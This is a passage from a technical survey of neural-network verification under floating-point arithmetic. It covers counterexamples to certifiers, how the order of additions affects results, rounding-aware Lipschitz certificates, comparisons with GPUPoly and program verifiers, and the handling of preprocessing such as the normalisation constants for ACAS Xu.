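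Verifying a slightly larger ε or requiring a minimum margin does not guarantee that the result holds in floating-point arithmetic, and neither does subtracting a safety constant from a certified radius. Jia and Rinard point out that a network can multiply its scores by any factor. If the last layer multiplies every score by ten million, it also multiplies every earlier rounding error by ten million, so a required margin of 0.001 gives little protection.

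### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Murray tested whether a method can be conservative enough for its certificates to hold despite rounding on ordinary networks, a question raised by CROWN's results. The test used the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate must come from the network's execution. The certifier is also conservative, because its Lipschitz constant L usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall.

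A conservative value of L cannot cover every case. As ε shrinks, the required margin L × ε approaches zero but the rounding error does not, so for a small enough ε an input can pass the check with a margin smaller than the rounding error. A larger L only reduces the ε at which this happens. The floating-point program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are as close together as the format allows.

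To find such cases, Murray started from test images, used a standard attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the distance to find two points on opposite sides of it. The search found counterexamples for all three of Tobler and colleagues' image models, and Murray stopped at 30 per model and format. A separate program confirmed each counterexample in exact arithmetic.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Radii at which certificates were false |
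|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The radii of the counterexamples depend on the precision of the floating-point format. In float32 they are at least 70,000 times smaller than the radii at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the models (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). No practical perturbation is that small. The counterexamples therefore prove that the certifier is not practically sound, but provide little evidence about its everyday use.

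Murray therefore also tested whether another image could refute the certificate of an actual test image at the standard radius, which is closer to what a user would want to know. Both images had to have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file. For every certified test image, an attack with 200 steps and five restarts searched the input set for an image that the float32 program classifies differently. It found none for the three models as trained. To refute such a certificate, the rounding errors would have to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which the check overstates the possible fall in the margin. For most test images, these amounts are far larger than the rounding errors.

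The outcome changed when Murray altered the weights. The MNIST model has no bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer constants that cancel the effect. In real arithmetic the network's scores hardly change, and the certifier's calculation stays the same because the Lipschitz constants do not depend on biases. In float32, neighbouring numbers just below one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden values. Computing the output layer adds further rounding errors in proportion to the inflated values. Subtracting the constants returns the scores to their small original size but does not remove the errors, which are about a million times larger than before.

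| Model | Standard ε | Refuted, as trained | Refuted, with cancelling biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The altered models look normal in testing. Test accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two models lost less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The attack can miss violations, so the counts in the table are minimums, and the zeros do not prove that the models as trained have no false certificates at these radii.

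### When the order of addition is unknown

Murray's counterexamples all concern one fixed way of running the network. Szász and colleagues show that outward rounding, the established remedy for errors inside a verifier, is not enough when the order of additions can vary.

The simplest case is a sum of fixed numbers. An expression tree specifies the order and grouping of the additions. A verifier can follow the same tree with outward-rounded intervals, so that at every step the interval contains both the exact sum and the sum that the program computes with ordinary rounding. By Proposition 6.1, which follows from this, the final interval contains the exact sum whatever tree the verifier uses. If the verifier uses the tree that gives the program's smallest possible result, the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower bound for every other order. Likewise, if it uses the tree that gives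 the largest possible result, the upper end is a valid upper bound for every other order. Interval propagation is therefore practically sound in a deterministic environment with a known tree.

Proposition 6.2 states that an arbitrary tree offers no such protection. If the environment permits every order, there are always a tree and an input for which the verifier's interval misses a result that the program can produce. The proof adds three numbers, 1, 1 and 2²⁴, in float32. If the verifier adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Float32 can represent both results exactly, so outward rounding does not widen the interval, which is the single point 16,777,218. If the program starts with 2²⁴ instead, it loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

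Proposition 6.3 shows that no simple order of addition, such as largest first, always gives the smallest result. For the numbers 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, float32 gives 2²⁴ + 6 when the largest is added first and 2²⁴ + 4 when the smallest are added first. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard in general, as is the related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. More sophisticated verifiers have the same problem. For a plain sum, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic along the verifier's own summation tree. DeepZ, which tracks how values depend on one another, adds an error allowance to its intervals, but a slightly longer sum still produces a result outside them.

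To test actual verifiers, the researchers designed four sums whose computed values depend on the environment. In the table, ω is 2²⁴ in float32 and 2⁵³ in float64, the point at which adding 1 first has no effect.

| Name | Sum | Exact value | Computed left to right | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 0 | 1 in a more precise format |
| Order1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 15 | 0 | 1 to 15 in many other orders |
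| Order2 | 512 times 2/512, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 in many other orders |
| Order3 | 512 times 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 in a few other orders |

They used these sums to build versions of an MNIST classifier that work normally in some environments and give wrong classes in others. The two versions based on precision were 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% accurate in the other. The researchers ran the versions based on order in the PyTorch and Flux libraries, on a CPU and a GPU, with batches of 1 or 10 images.

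| Version and batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1, 1 image | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order1, 10 images | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order2, 1 image | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order2, 10 images | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order3, either size | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

With Order1, whether the classifier works depends on the batch size, even on the same GPU and library. A tester who evaluates images in batches of ten on the GPU would find the model accurate, but a user who submits one image at a time would get the wrong class almost every time.

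The researchers then ran the verifiers on the first 100 test images. Complete verifiers had certified 97 of these for the original classifier. If a certificate has to cover every environment, no images should be certified for the altered versions. In the next table, "found" means the verifier certified no images, and "missed" means it issued false certificates.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
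|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN with branch-and-bound (three configurations) | missed | found | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

Where a verifier missed the problem, it generally certified as many images as for the original classifier. Some of the successes also mean less than they seem to. MIPVerify and MN-BaB found Order1 because their calculations happened to produce the value that makes the classifier fail, so the network they analyzed was already wrong on unmodified images. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2, which the methods do not guarantee, to wider intervals and possibly to a lucky order of operations.

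The test is demanding because the verifiers received no description of the deployment environment and had to be right about every environment. The results for Order3 depend entirely on this requirement, since that classifier worked normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. Szász and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that listing every order a complex system might use is very hard. Their results for Precision and Order2 do not depend on this argument, because the wrong behaviour there occurred in environments that people actually use.

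### How large the risk is

For a network with ordinary weights, running in float32 on ordinary images, the risk appears to be very small. Murray's search of the certified test images found no violation, and label changes were rare across the hardware that Schlögl and colleagues tested. This is because rounding errors in such networks are tiny, and few inputs lie close enough to a decision boundary for those errors to matter.

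This evidence is limited because Murray tested only three fully connected networks with one conservative certifier. A complete verifier such as MIPVerify has no comparable safety margin, and Jia and Rinard refuted its certificates at standard radii when they could choose the brightness of the image. At the lower precision of float16, Murray's counterexamples reached radii of 9 × 10⁻³, only about 15 to 35 times smaller than the standard ones.

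Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that the varying order of parallel additions on a GPU can by itself cause a misclassification, without any change to the weights, particularly close to the decision boundary. They studied a linear classifier and several graph neural networks. They also found that other work running on the same GPU can influence the order, so an attacker might affect the result without touching the model or the input. They estimate that standard robustness results that ignore such machine-level details may be up to 4.6% too high. This estimate concerns robustness assessments in general and is not a rate of false certificates.

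The reassuring results no longer apply if someone may have chosen the inputs or weights to exploit this gap. BIFOLD, a machine learning institute in Berlin, describes specially crafted images that an unchanged network classifies differently depending on the mathematical library used. Someone who can alter the weights has even more control. Möller and colleagues showed that a manipulated model can label a chosen image differently on different GPUs while keeping almost all of its accuracy.

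The two assessments are compatible because they concern different users. A company that trained its own network and runs it in float32 has little reason to worry about rounding at ordinary radii, although it has no proof that rounding is harmless. The same reasoning does not apply to a network downloaded from a stranger, even if the real-number model has a certificate. Murray's altered MNIST model has the same Lipschitz constants as the original and nearly the same margins, so the certifier's results for the two are almost identical. To distinguish them, a verifier has to bound the rounding error of the deployed program.

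## Verification methods that account for floating-point inference

A verifier can account for rounding in the deployed program by bounding how far the program's outputs can differ from those of the real-number model, then requiring a margin larger than that bound. It can also analyse the floating-point operations directly, which is more precise but much slower. Murray developed a method of the first kind for Lipschitz-based certification.

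### A Lipschitz certificate with an allowance for rounding

The ordinary check certifies an input x if the margin at x exceeds L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-number model. The floating-point program has no Lipschitz constant, so Murray keeps L and computes a separate bound on the rounding error. This bound must hold at every input within ε of x.

The calculation starts with a single neuron, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products. The program rounds each product once when it computes it, and again in every addition that includes it, of which there are at most n − 1. Each rounding changes the value by a relative error of at most u, so after n roundings the relative error is at most

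γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

The error of the whole sum is then at most γₙ times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for products very close to zero. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, γₙ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in float32. In float16 it is about 0.47, so the bound allows an error of almost half the sum of the absolute values.

The bound holds for every order of addition, because no order rounds a term more than n times. For example, a float32 program that adds 2²⁴, 1 and 1 from left to right returns a result that is too small by 2. Interval arithmetic that adds the two ones first produces an interval that excludes this result. The bound, γ₃ times the sum, is about 3, so it covers the error of 2.

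Adding the neuron's bias rounds the result once more, which raises the factor slightly, from γₙ to κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ).

The certifier then works through the network one layer at a time and keeps two numbers for each layer k. The first, rₖ, is an upper bound on the length of the layer's exact output vector. The second, Dₖ, is an upper bound on the distance between the exact output and the computed one. Both must hold for every input within ε of x. At the input, r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, and D₀ = 0 because the program receives the input exactly. For a ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, the first bound grows according to

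rₖ = ‖W‖ rₖ₋₁ + ‖b‖

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm.

Before computing Dₖ, the certifier must rule out overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the format. The largest finite number is 65,504 in float16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in float32, and the formula for γₙ does not apply to results beyond that limit. The computed vector entering layer k has length at most rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁. Using this length and the weights, the certifier bounds the largest single product and the largest possible sum, including rounding and the bias. If either bound reaches the format's limit, the certifier does not certify the input. The overflow check for each layer uses only the previous layer's error bound, so the argument is not circular.

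Once a layer passes, its error bound is

Dₖ = αDₖ₋₁ + β, with α = ‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖ and β = κ‖|W|‖ rₖ₋₁ + u‖b‖ + a tiny term

Here |W| is the matrix of the weights' absolute values, α is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β is the new error the layer adds.

Suppose that r₀ = 10 and that every layer has ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 3 and no bias. In float32, a first layer with 784 inputs adds an error of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10, or about 0.0014. A second layer with 128 inputs barely magnifies this error and adds about 0.0002, for a total of 0.0016. In float16, the error bound for the first layer alone is about 14, which gives no useful information about the computed output because the exact output vector has a length of at most 10.

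### Why the certificate charges for rounding twice

At the last layer, the certifier turns these bounds into a bound E on the difference between the computed margin and the exact margin. The two scores in a margin come from separate sums, so their rounding errors may not cancel, and E has to include both. The certifier computes E once for the input x itself (E_centre) and once for all inputs within ε of it (E_ball). It issues a certificate if, for every competing class,

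computed margin at x − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

Both terms are necessary because L applies only to the real-number model, while the floating-point program computes the margins at x and at another input x′. The proof therefore goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at x′, and finally to the computed margin at x′. The margin can shrink by up to one rounding bound in each of the first and last steps, and by up to Lε in the middle step.

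With a computed margin of 0.50 and Lε = 0.42, the ordinary check passes because 0.50 is greater than 0.42. If the two rounding bounds are 0.02 and 0.03, the remaining margin is 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the certifier issues a certificate. If the bounds are 0.04 and 0.06, the remaining margin is −0.02, and the certifier does not issue one.

The second case also shows why subtracting only E_ball is not enough. That would leave 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.02, and the input would pass. But the exact margin at x may be only 0.46. It can then fall to 0.04 at x′, where a rounding error of 0.06 would make the computed margin negative. A failed check means that the method cannot rule out such an x′, though one may not exist.

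This condition distinguishes the original MNIST model from the one with added biases of one million that cancel, which the ordinary certifier could not do. The biases affect r but not L. A vector of 128 biases of one million has a length of about 11 million, which, multiplied by κ, gives an error allowance of about 87 for each unit of weight in the output layer. Murray's method certifies nothing on the three altered models at the standard radii. It also rejects every counterexample that the earlier searches found for the unaltered models, in all three number formats.

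### What the allowance costs

A stricter check certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured the reduction on six networks. Three are the image models of Tobler and colleagues, two classify handwritten characters (EMNIST), and one classifies particle-physics events (HIGGS). The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each check certifies at the model's standard radius.

| Model | Real arithmetic assumed | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
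|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The method loses only 24 of 9,574 certificates on MNIST but more than half on CIFAR-10. The difference comes from the inputs, because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with ε. On CIFAR-10 the input bound r₀ is on average 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST model with 62 classes. As a result, the average allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than the average Lε. Network size does not explain the difference, because that EMNIST model has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 model and loses little more than one percentage point.

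Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

Most of the lost certificates on CIFAR-10 are lost because the bound is pessimistic, not because the program's error is large. The formula for rₖ assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens. The last column of the table replaces some of these worst cases with measurements. Before deployment, the developer also runs the network in float64, which can store every float32 weight exactly. The float32 error at x is at most the distance between the float32 and float64 outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a bound on the tiny float64 error. This measurement alone raises the CIFAR-10 figure from 18.90% to 30.14%.

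A measurement at x can give a smaller rₖ for other inputs, although it cannot directly bound the error at them. This rₖ is the length of the layer's float64 output at x, plus the most that a change of ε in the input can add to that length, plus float64's error. Using these smaller values throughout gives 32.95% and does not weaken the guarantee, because each is still a valid upper bound.

In float16, the method certifies nothing on any of the models. For CIFAR-10, it does not run the calculation, because n × u is 1.5 at the first layer and the certifier rejects any layer where this product is 1 or more. In float64, the allowance is too small to remove any certificate.

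### Bound propagation and the dispute over GPUPoly

Few verifiers for networks of this size are claimed to cover floating-point execution. Murray compares the certificate with ERAN, a toolkit from ETH Zurich and the only other such public verifier Murray knows of. ERAN includes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors.

DeepPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced GPUPoly, a GPU version of this method that accounts for rounding. GPUPoly replaces every coefficient with an interval and rounds the interval's ends outward. It also moves each term of a sum to the next representable number in the unfavourable direction, because the deployed program might add the terms in a different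 order. The intervals double the memory needed and more than double the number of operations. GPUPoly cannot use standard linear-algebra libraries, because they do not control the rounding direction.

GPUPoly's developers state that its verification results hold for every rounding mode and every order of addition. Szász and colleagues dispute such claims. Their Proposition 6.5 shows that some sums still fall outside the interval widened by the technique that GPUPoly and DeepZ both use, although they did not test GPUPoly itself.

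For example, suppose a program sums 2²⁴ and one hundred ones in float32. If it starts with 2²⁴, it loses every 1 to rounding and returns 2²⁴. If the verifier adds the ones first, they contribute almost exactly 100. Widening each term by one floating-point step lowers 2²⁴ by 1 and the ones by less than a hundred-thousandth in total, so the lower end of the verifier's interval is about 2²⁴ + 98, far above the program's result. Murray's bound avoids this problem because it grows with the number of terms, whereas the widening of the largest term stays at one step.

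The next table compares how many certificates remain after each tool accounts for float32 rounding. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. Murray's float32 figures include the measurements described above.

| Model | Murray's method, real | Murray's method, float32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, float32, adjusted | GPUPoly, float32, as shipped |
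|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The shipped version of GPUPoly does its own analysis in float32, so its intervals widen quickly regardless of the network. Murray thought this handicap would distort the comparison, so built an adjusted version that analyses the network in float64 but widens each product by the float32 rounding error. The adjusted version still loses most of its certificates on three of the five models. Its allowances apply to every product in the analysis and accumulate across the network's width and depth, while Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin.

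These percentages are not directly comparable. Murray's method measures the Euclidean length of the change, but GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel separately. Murray converted the radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs, which turns 0.3 into about 0.0107 for MNIST. The resulting box lies inside the original ball, so GPUPoly had a weaker property to prove. The adjusted version also underestimates rounding error, because it treats float32 additions as if they were done in float64 and ignores the rounding of the input. Its certificates are therefore not guaranteed to hold in float32, and a sound version would certify no more images.

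Both of these differences favour GPUPoly, but the choice of networks favours Murray's method because all five were trained for Lipschitz-based certification. The comparison is good evidence that GPUPoly's way of accounting for rounding is a serious disadvantage on such networks, but the ranking might change with a different training method. Murray's method is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the adjusted GPUPoly on a data-centre graphics card.

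### Following the program's own order of addition

If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can propagate bounds in that order using the program's precision and rounding rules, as Szász and colleagues showed. It then does not need a worst-case bound over all orders.

To bound the float32 sum of 2²⁴, 1 and 1, a verifier that adds in the program's order starts with 2²⁴ + 1, which float32 cannot represent. Rounding outward gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Adding the second 1 and rounding outward again gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 4, which contains both the program's result, 2²⁴, and the exact sum, 2²⁴ + 2.

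Without that knowledge, outward rounding guarantees only that the computed bounds contain the exact result. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) therefore claims soundness only for real arithmetic.

The order of operations is hard to determine because it varies so much between systems. Szász and colleagues therefore expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, and they do not propose an implementation. The approach suits a small controller that runs fixed code on one processor better than it suits a cloud service.

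### Encoding rounding errors as constraints

Mixed-integer programming can also account for the deployed program's rounding errors. The usual encoding sets the input of each ReLU equal to an exact weighted sum s. To allow for rounding, an encoding can add a variable for the computed sum and constrain it to lie between s − e and s + e, where e bounds the rounding error. The solver then searches for an input and a combination of errors that violate the property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every program whose rounding errors stay within these bounds.

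Yang and colleagues published a verifier of this kind, FMIPVerify, in 2024. According to Murray, they tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks at most about a tenth the size of those in Murray's evaluation. Such a verifier can encode the network's rounding correctly and still produce a false certificate if the solver's own arithmetic is wrong, as it was in the experiments by Zombori and colleagues.

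### Translating the network into C

An ONNX file does not specify the order of operations, but a C program does. A developer can therefore translate the network into C and give it to a program verifier, a tool that checks ordinary software. For the small two-input network from the first section, the query would look roughly like this:

```
float x1 = any_float(), x2 = any_float();
assume(0 <= x1 && x1 <= 1 && 0 <= x2 && x2 <= 1);
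network(x1, x2, &a, &b);
if (!(a > b)) error();
```

The verifier tries to prove that no pair of float32 inputs leads to the call to `error`. If `network` adds 2²⁴ to score a and then subtracts 2²⁴ from the result, a correct program verifier should find the violation at x₁ = 0.125 and x₂ = 0, because it analyses the float32 operations in the order they appear in the code.

Such tools can also catch subtler effects, such as rounding that makes a function decrease where it should not. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic. In float32 it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of 15.00000286, because rounding makes the denominator grow proportionally more than the numerator.

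*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing program verifiers handle neural networks. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of the programs ("safe") and does not hold in the other 462 ("unsafe").

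The researchers needed to know the right answer for each program in advance. For single mathematical functions and for networks with only one input, they could test every float32 value in the relevant range. They built other programs so that the answer followed from the construction, for example by encoding logical formulas known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A third group came from the neural-network verification competition, and for these programs they reran the known counterexamples on the C code. For two properties, none of the counterexamples worked on the C code, so the researchers removed both properties from the benchmark. The labels for the 125 safe programs in this group are less certain than the rest because the researchers had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

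They then ran eight program verifiers with up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. "Inconclusive" includes timeouts, exhausted memory and errors.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
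| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, or reports of violations that do not exist. Many of these came from functions such as the exponential, which some verifiers treat as able to return almost any value. When Manino and colleagues added source code for these functions to the programs, CBMC's errors fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. Other tools became less reliable, and even ESBMC produced three false alarms.

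PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because they are false certificates. Of its 34 "safe" answers, 10 were for programs that violate the property. A precise model of floating-point arithmetic does not protect against mistakes elsewhere in a verifier. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 210 false "safe" answers on this benchmark because one of its proof techniques was implemented incorrectly. Its developers discovered the fault only after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version, shown in the table, made no errors, the 2025 version made ten, and the 2026 version made none but solved only 114 programs. The researchers work on ESBMC, although they ran it without changes.

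Network size is the other obstacle. The verifiers did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, where they answered 42% of the queries correctly on average. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 queries about networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, and 10 of those were about networks with four neurons per layer. None of the eight tools solved any of the 35 queries about networks that estimate probability densities. Murray's smallest model has 216,000 parameters, more than any network in the benchmark. For now, translation to C is practical for checking individual components and very small networks.

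### Integer and fixed-point arithmetic

Changing the deployed program may be easier than analysing its floating-point behaviour. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic would allow practically sound verification, and cite 2023 work by Lohar and colleagues in which the rounding error has a known bound.

A fixed-point number is a whole number with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1/256, for example, the program stores 0.1 as 26, which stands for about 0.1016. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the space set aside for it, so the order of addition makes no difference. Suppose a neuron multiplies 784 inputs by 784 weights, all stored as whole numbers between −128 and 127. Each product is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so the total stays below 13 million. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so the total cannot overflow.

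Rounding occurs only when the program converts the total back to the smaller range for the next layer. A verifier can reproduce this step exactly if it is given the scale, the rounding rule and the way the program handles values outside the range. If the program does the conversion in floating point, that step needs a separate error bound.

The verifier also has to analyse the fixed-point network. Storing 0.1 as 0.1016 changes the function the network computes, so a certificate for the original floating-point model does not automatically apply.

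### Assumptions about the hardware

Each of these methods depends on assumptions about the deployed system's arithmetic. Murray's proof assumes rounding to the nearest number. It also holds for other rounding modes if the error constants are doubled, and for every order of addition. However, the proof assistant has checked only the case of rounding to nearest with left-to-right addition. Outward-rounded intervals cover every rounding mode, provided the verifier uses the same order of operations and number format as the program. A constraint encoding covers the errors that its intervals allow for.

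A C program's source code does not fully determine its floating-point results. Manino and colleagues point out that the C99 standard lets each implementation decide how accurate basic floating-point operations are. A compiler may also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. With options that permit reordering, it could remove the addition and subtraction of 2²⁴ from the example. The certificate covers the source code under the verifier's assumptions, but the compiled program can behave differently.

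Subnormal numbers, the ones closest to zero, need separate treatment. In float32 these are the nonzero numbers smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude, which the format stores with fewer significant digits. Some software, such as TensorFlow, replaces them with zero. Murray shows on paper that larger constants make the certificate valid with or without this replacement. For a sum of 784 products, the extra allowance is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. GPUPoly's widening by one representable step does not cover the replacement, because one step from a subnormal number usually does not reach zero. A verifier that follows the program's order or its C code must account for whether the system makes the replacement. The problem does not arise in integer arithmetic, which has no subnormal numbers.

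Specialised hardware and fast algorithms remain the largest gap. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which is far more accurate than adding them in float16. A bound for that combination might make certification possible at low precision. Winograd convolution does not just reorder the original sum, so γₙ for that sum does not bound its error.

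Jia and Rinard warned in 2020 that people who deploy accelerated inference have few ways to obtain sound results, and this is still true of such deployments. In the evaluation, Murray avoided the problem by running every model one operation at a time on a single processor thread, after testing that the arithmetic followed the assumed rules. The certificates apply to that execution, so a company that verifies a model this way and then serves it through an optimised GPU library has to show separately that the library meets the same assumptions.

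## Preprocessing left out of the verified model

The third premise is that the encoded function includes every step applied to the input before the network's first layer. A verifier usually receives only the network f, but a deployed program first decodes, resizes or rescales the raw input x. If g is the combination of these steps, the system computes f(g(x)).

Suppose a verifier has proved P(f(z)) for every z in a set Z of network inputs, but the owner cares about a set X of raw inputs. The certificate covers all of X if

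g(X) ⊆ Z

which means that preprocessing turns every raw input in X into a point of Z. To see why this is enough, take any x in X. The point z = g(x) lies in Z, so P(f(z)) holds. If g(x) lies outside Z, the certificate does not rule out a violation there, because a network can satisfy P everywhere in Z and violate it just outside.

In the earlier example of sensor readings scaled to between −1 and 1, g(X) has four times the area of the verified square Z, and the violation lies in the part of g(X) outside Z. A Z larger than necessary does not weaken the guarantee, but it makes the proof harder, and the verifier may return a counterexample that no raw input can produce.

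Steps after the network need a similar condition. If a function u converts the network's output into the units of a requirement Q, then P(y) has to imply Q(u(y)) for every output y.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, show where the embedding gap between the problem's units and the network's units arises by dividing a safety proof for a whole system into three parts:

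1. The surrounding program is safe if its decision-making component meets a requirement in the problem's units.
2. Any network with a certain property in network units meets that requirement once it is combined with g and u.
3. The actual network has that property.

Network verifiers prove the third part. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks it, are suited to the first. Neither suits the second, because network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code or discrete values in g, and a theorem prover would require someone to write out the network property by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers therefore usually write the requirement separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree.

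### Converting a change in pixel values

Many image classifiers normalise each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation σ. The mean cancels when two images are compared, so a change of ε in a pixel becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input. For the red channel of colour photographs, a common value of σ is 0.229. A pixel change of 8/255, or about 0.031, then becomes about 0.137.

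If a query applies 8/255 directly to the normalised values, Z covers pixel changes of only 0.229 × 8/255, or about 1.8/255. The certificate may be correct, but it covers less than a quarter of the intended change in each pixel.

Each colour channel also needs its own conversion. With the usual standard deviations for green and blue, 0.224 and 0.225, the bounds are about 0.140 and 0.139. A query that uses a single bound for all three channels has to use the largest, rounded up. Limits on the Euclidean length of the change also need converting, because normalisation turns a ball of radius ε into an ellipsoid. The smallest ball that contains this ellipsoid has radius ε divided by the smallest standard deviation.

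### Converting a requirement on aircraft

The ACAS Xu benchmark has different constants for different inputs, and its output needs conversion too. Its property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the own aircraft. In that case, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. (Lower scores are better, and the network advises the action with the lowest one.)

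The constants come from the header of *acas.nnet*, a copy of an ACAS Xu network in a file format that Kyle Julian developed at Stanford. According to *NNet*, the documentation of that format, a program should subtract the mean from each input and divide the result by the range, then multiply each output by the range and add the mean. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second.

| Quantity | Requirement | Mean | Range | In network units |
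|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | 7.51888 | 373.94992 | at most 3.99113 |

For example, (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6, and (1,500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 = 3.99113. The distance of 55,947.691 feet looks oddly precise, probably because someone chose 0.6 in network units and converted it to feet.

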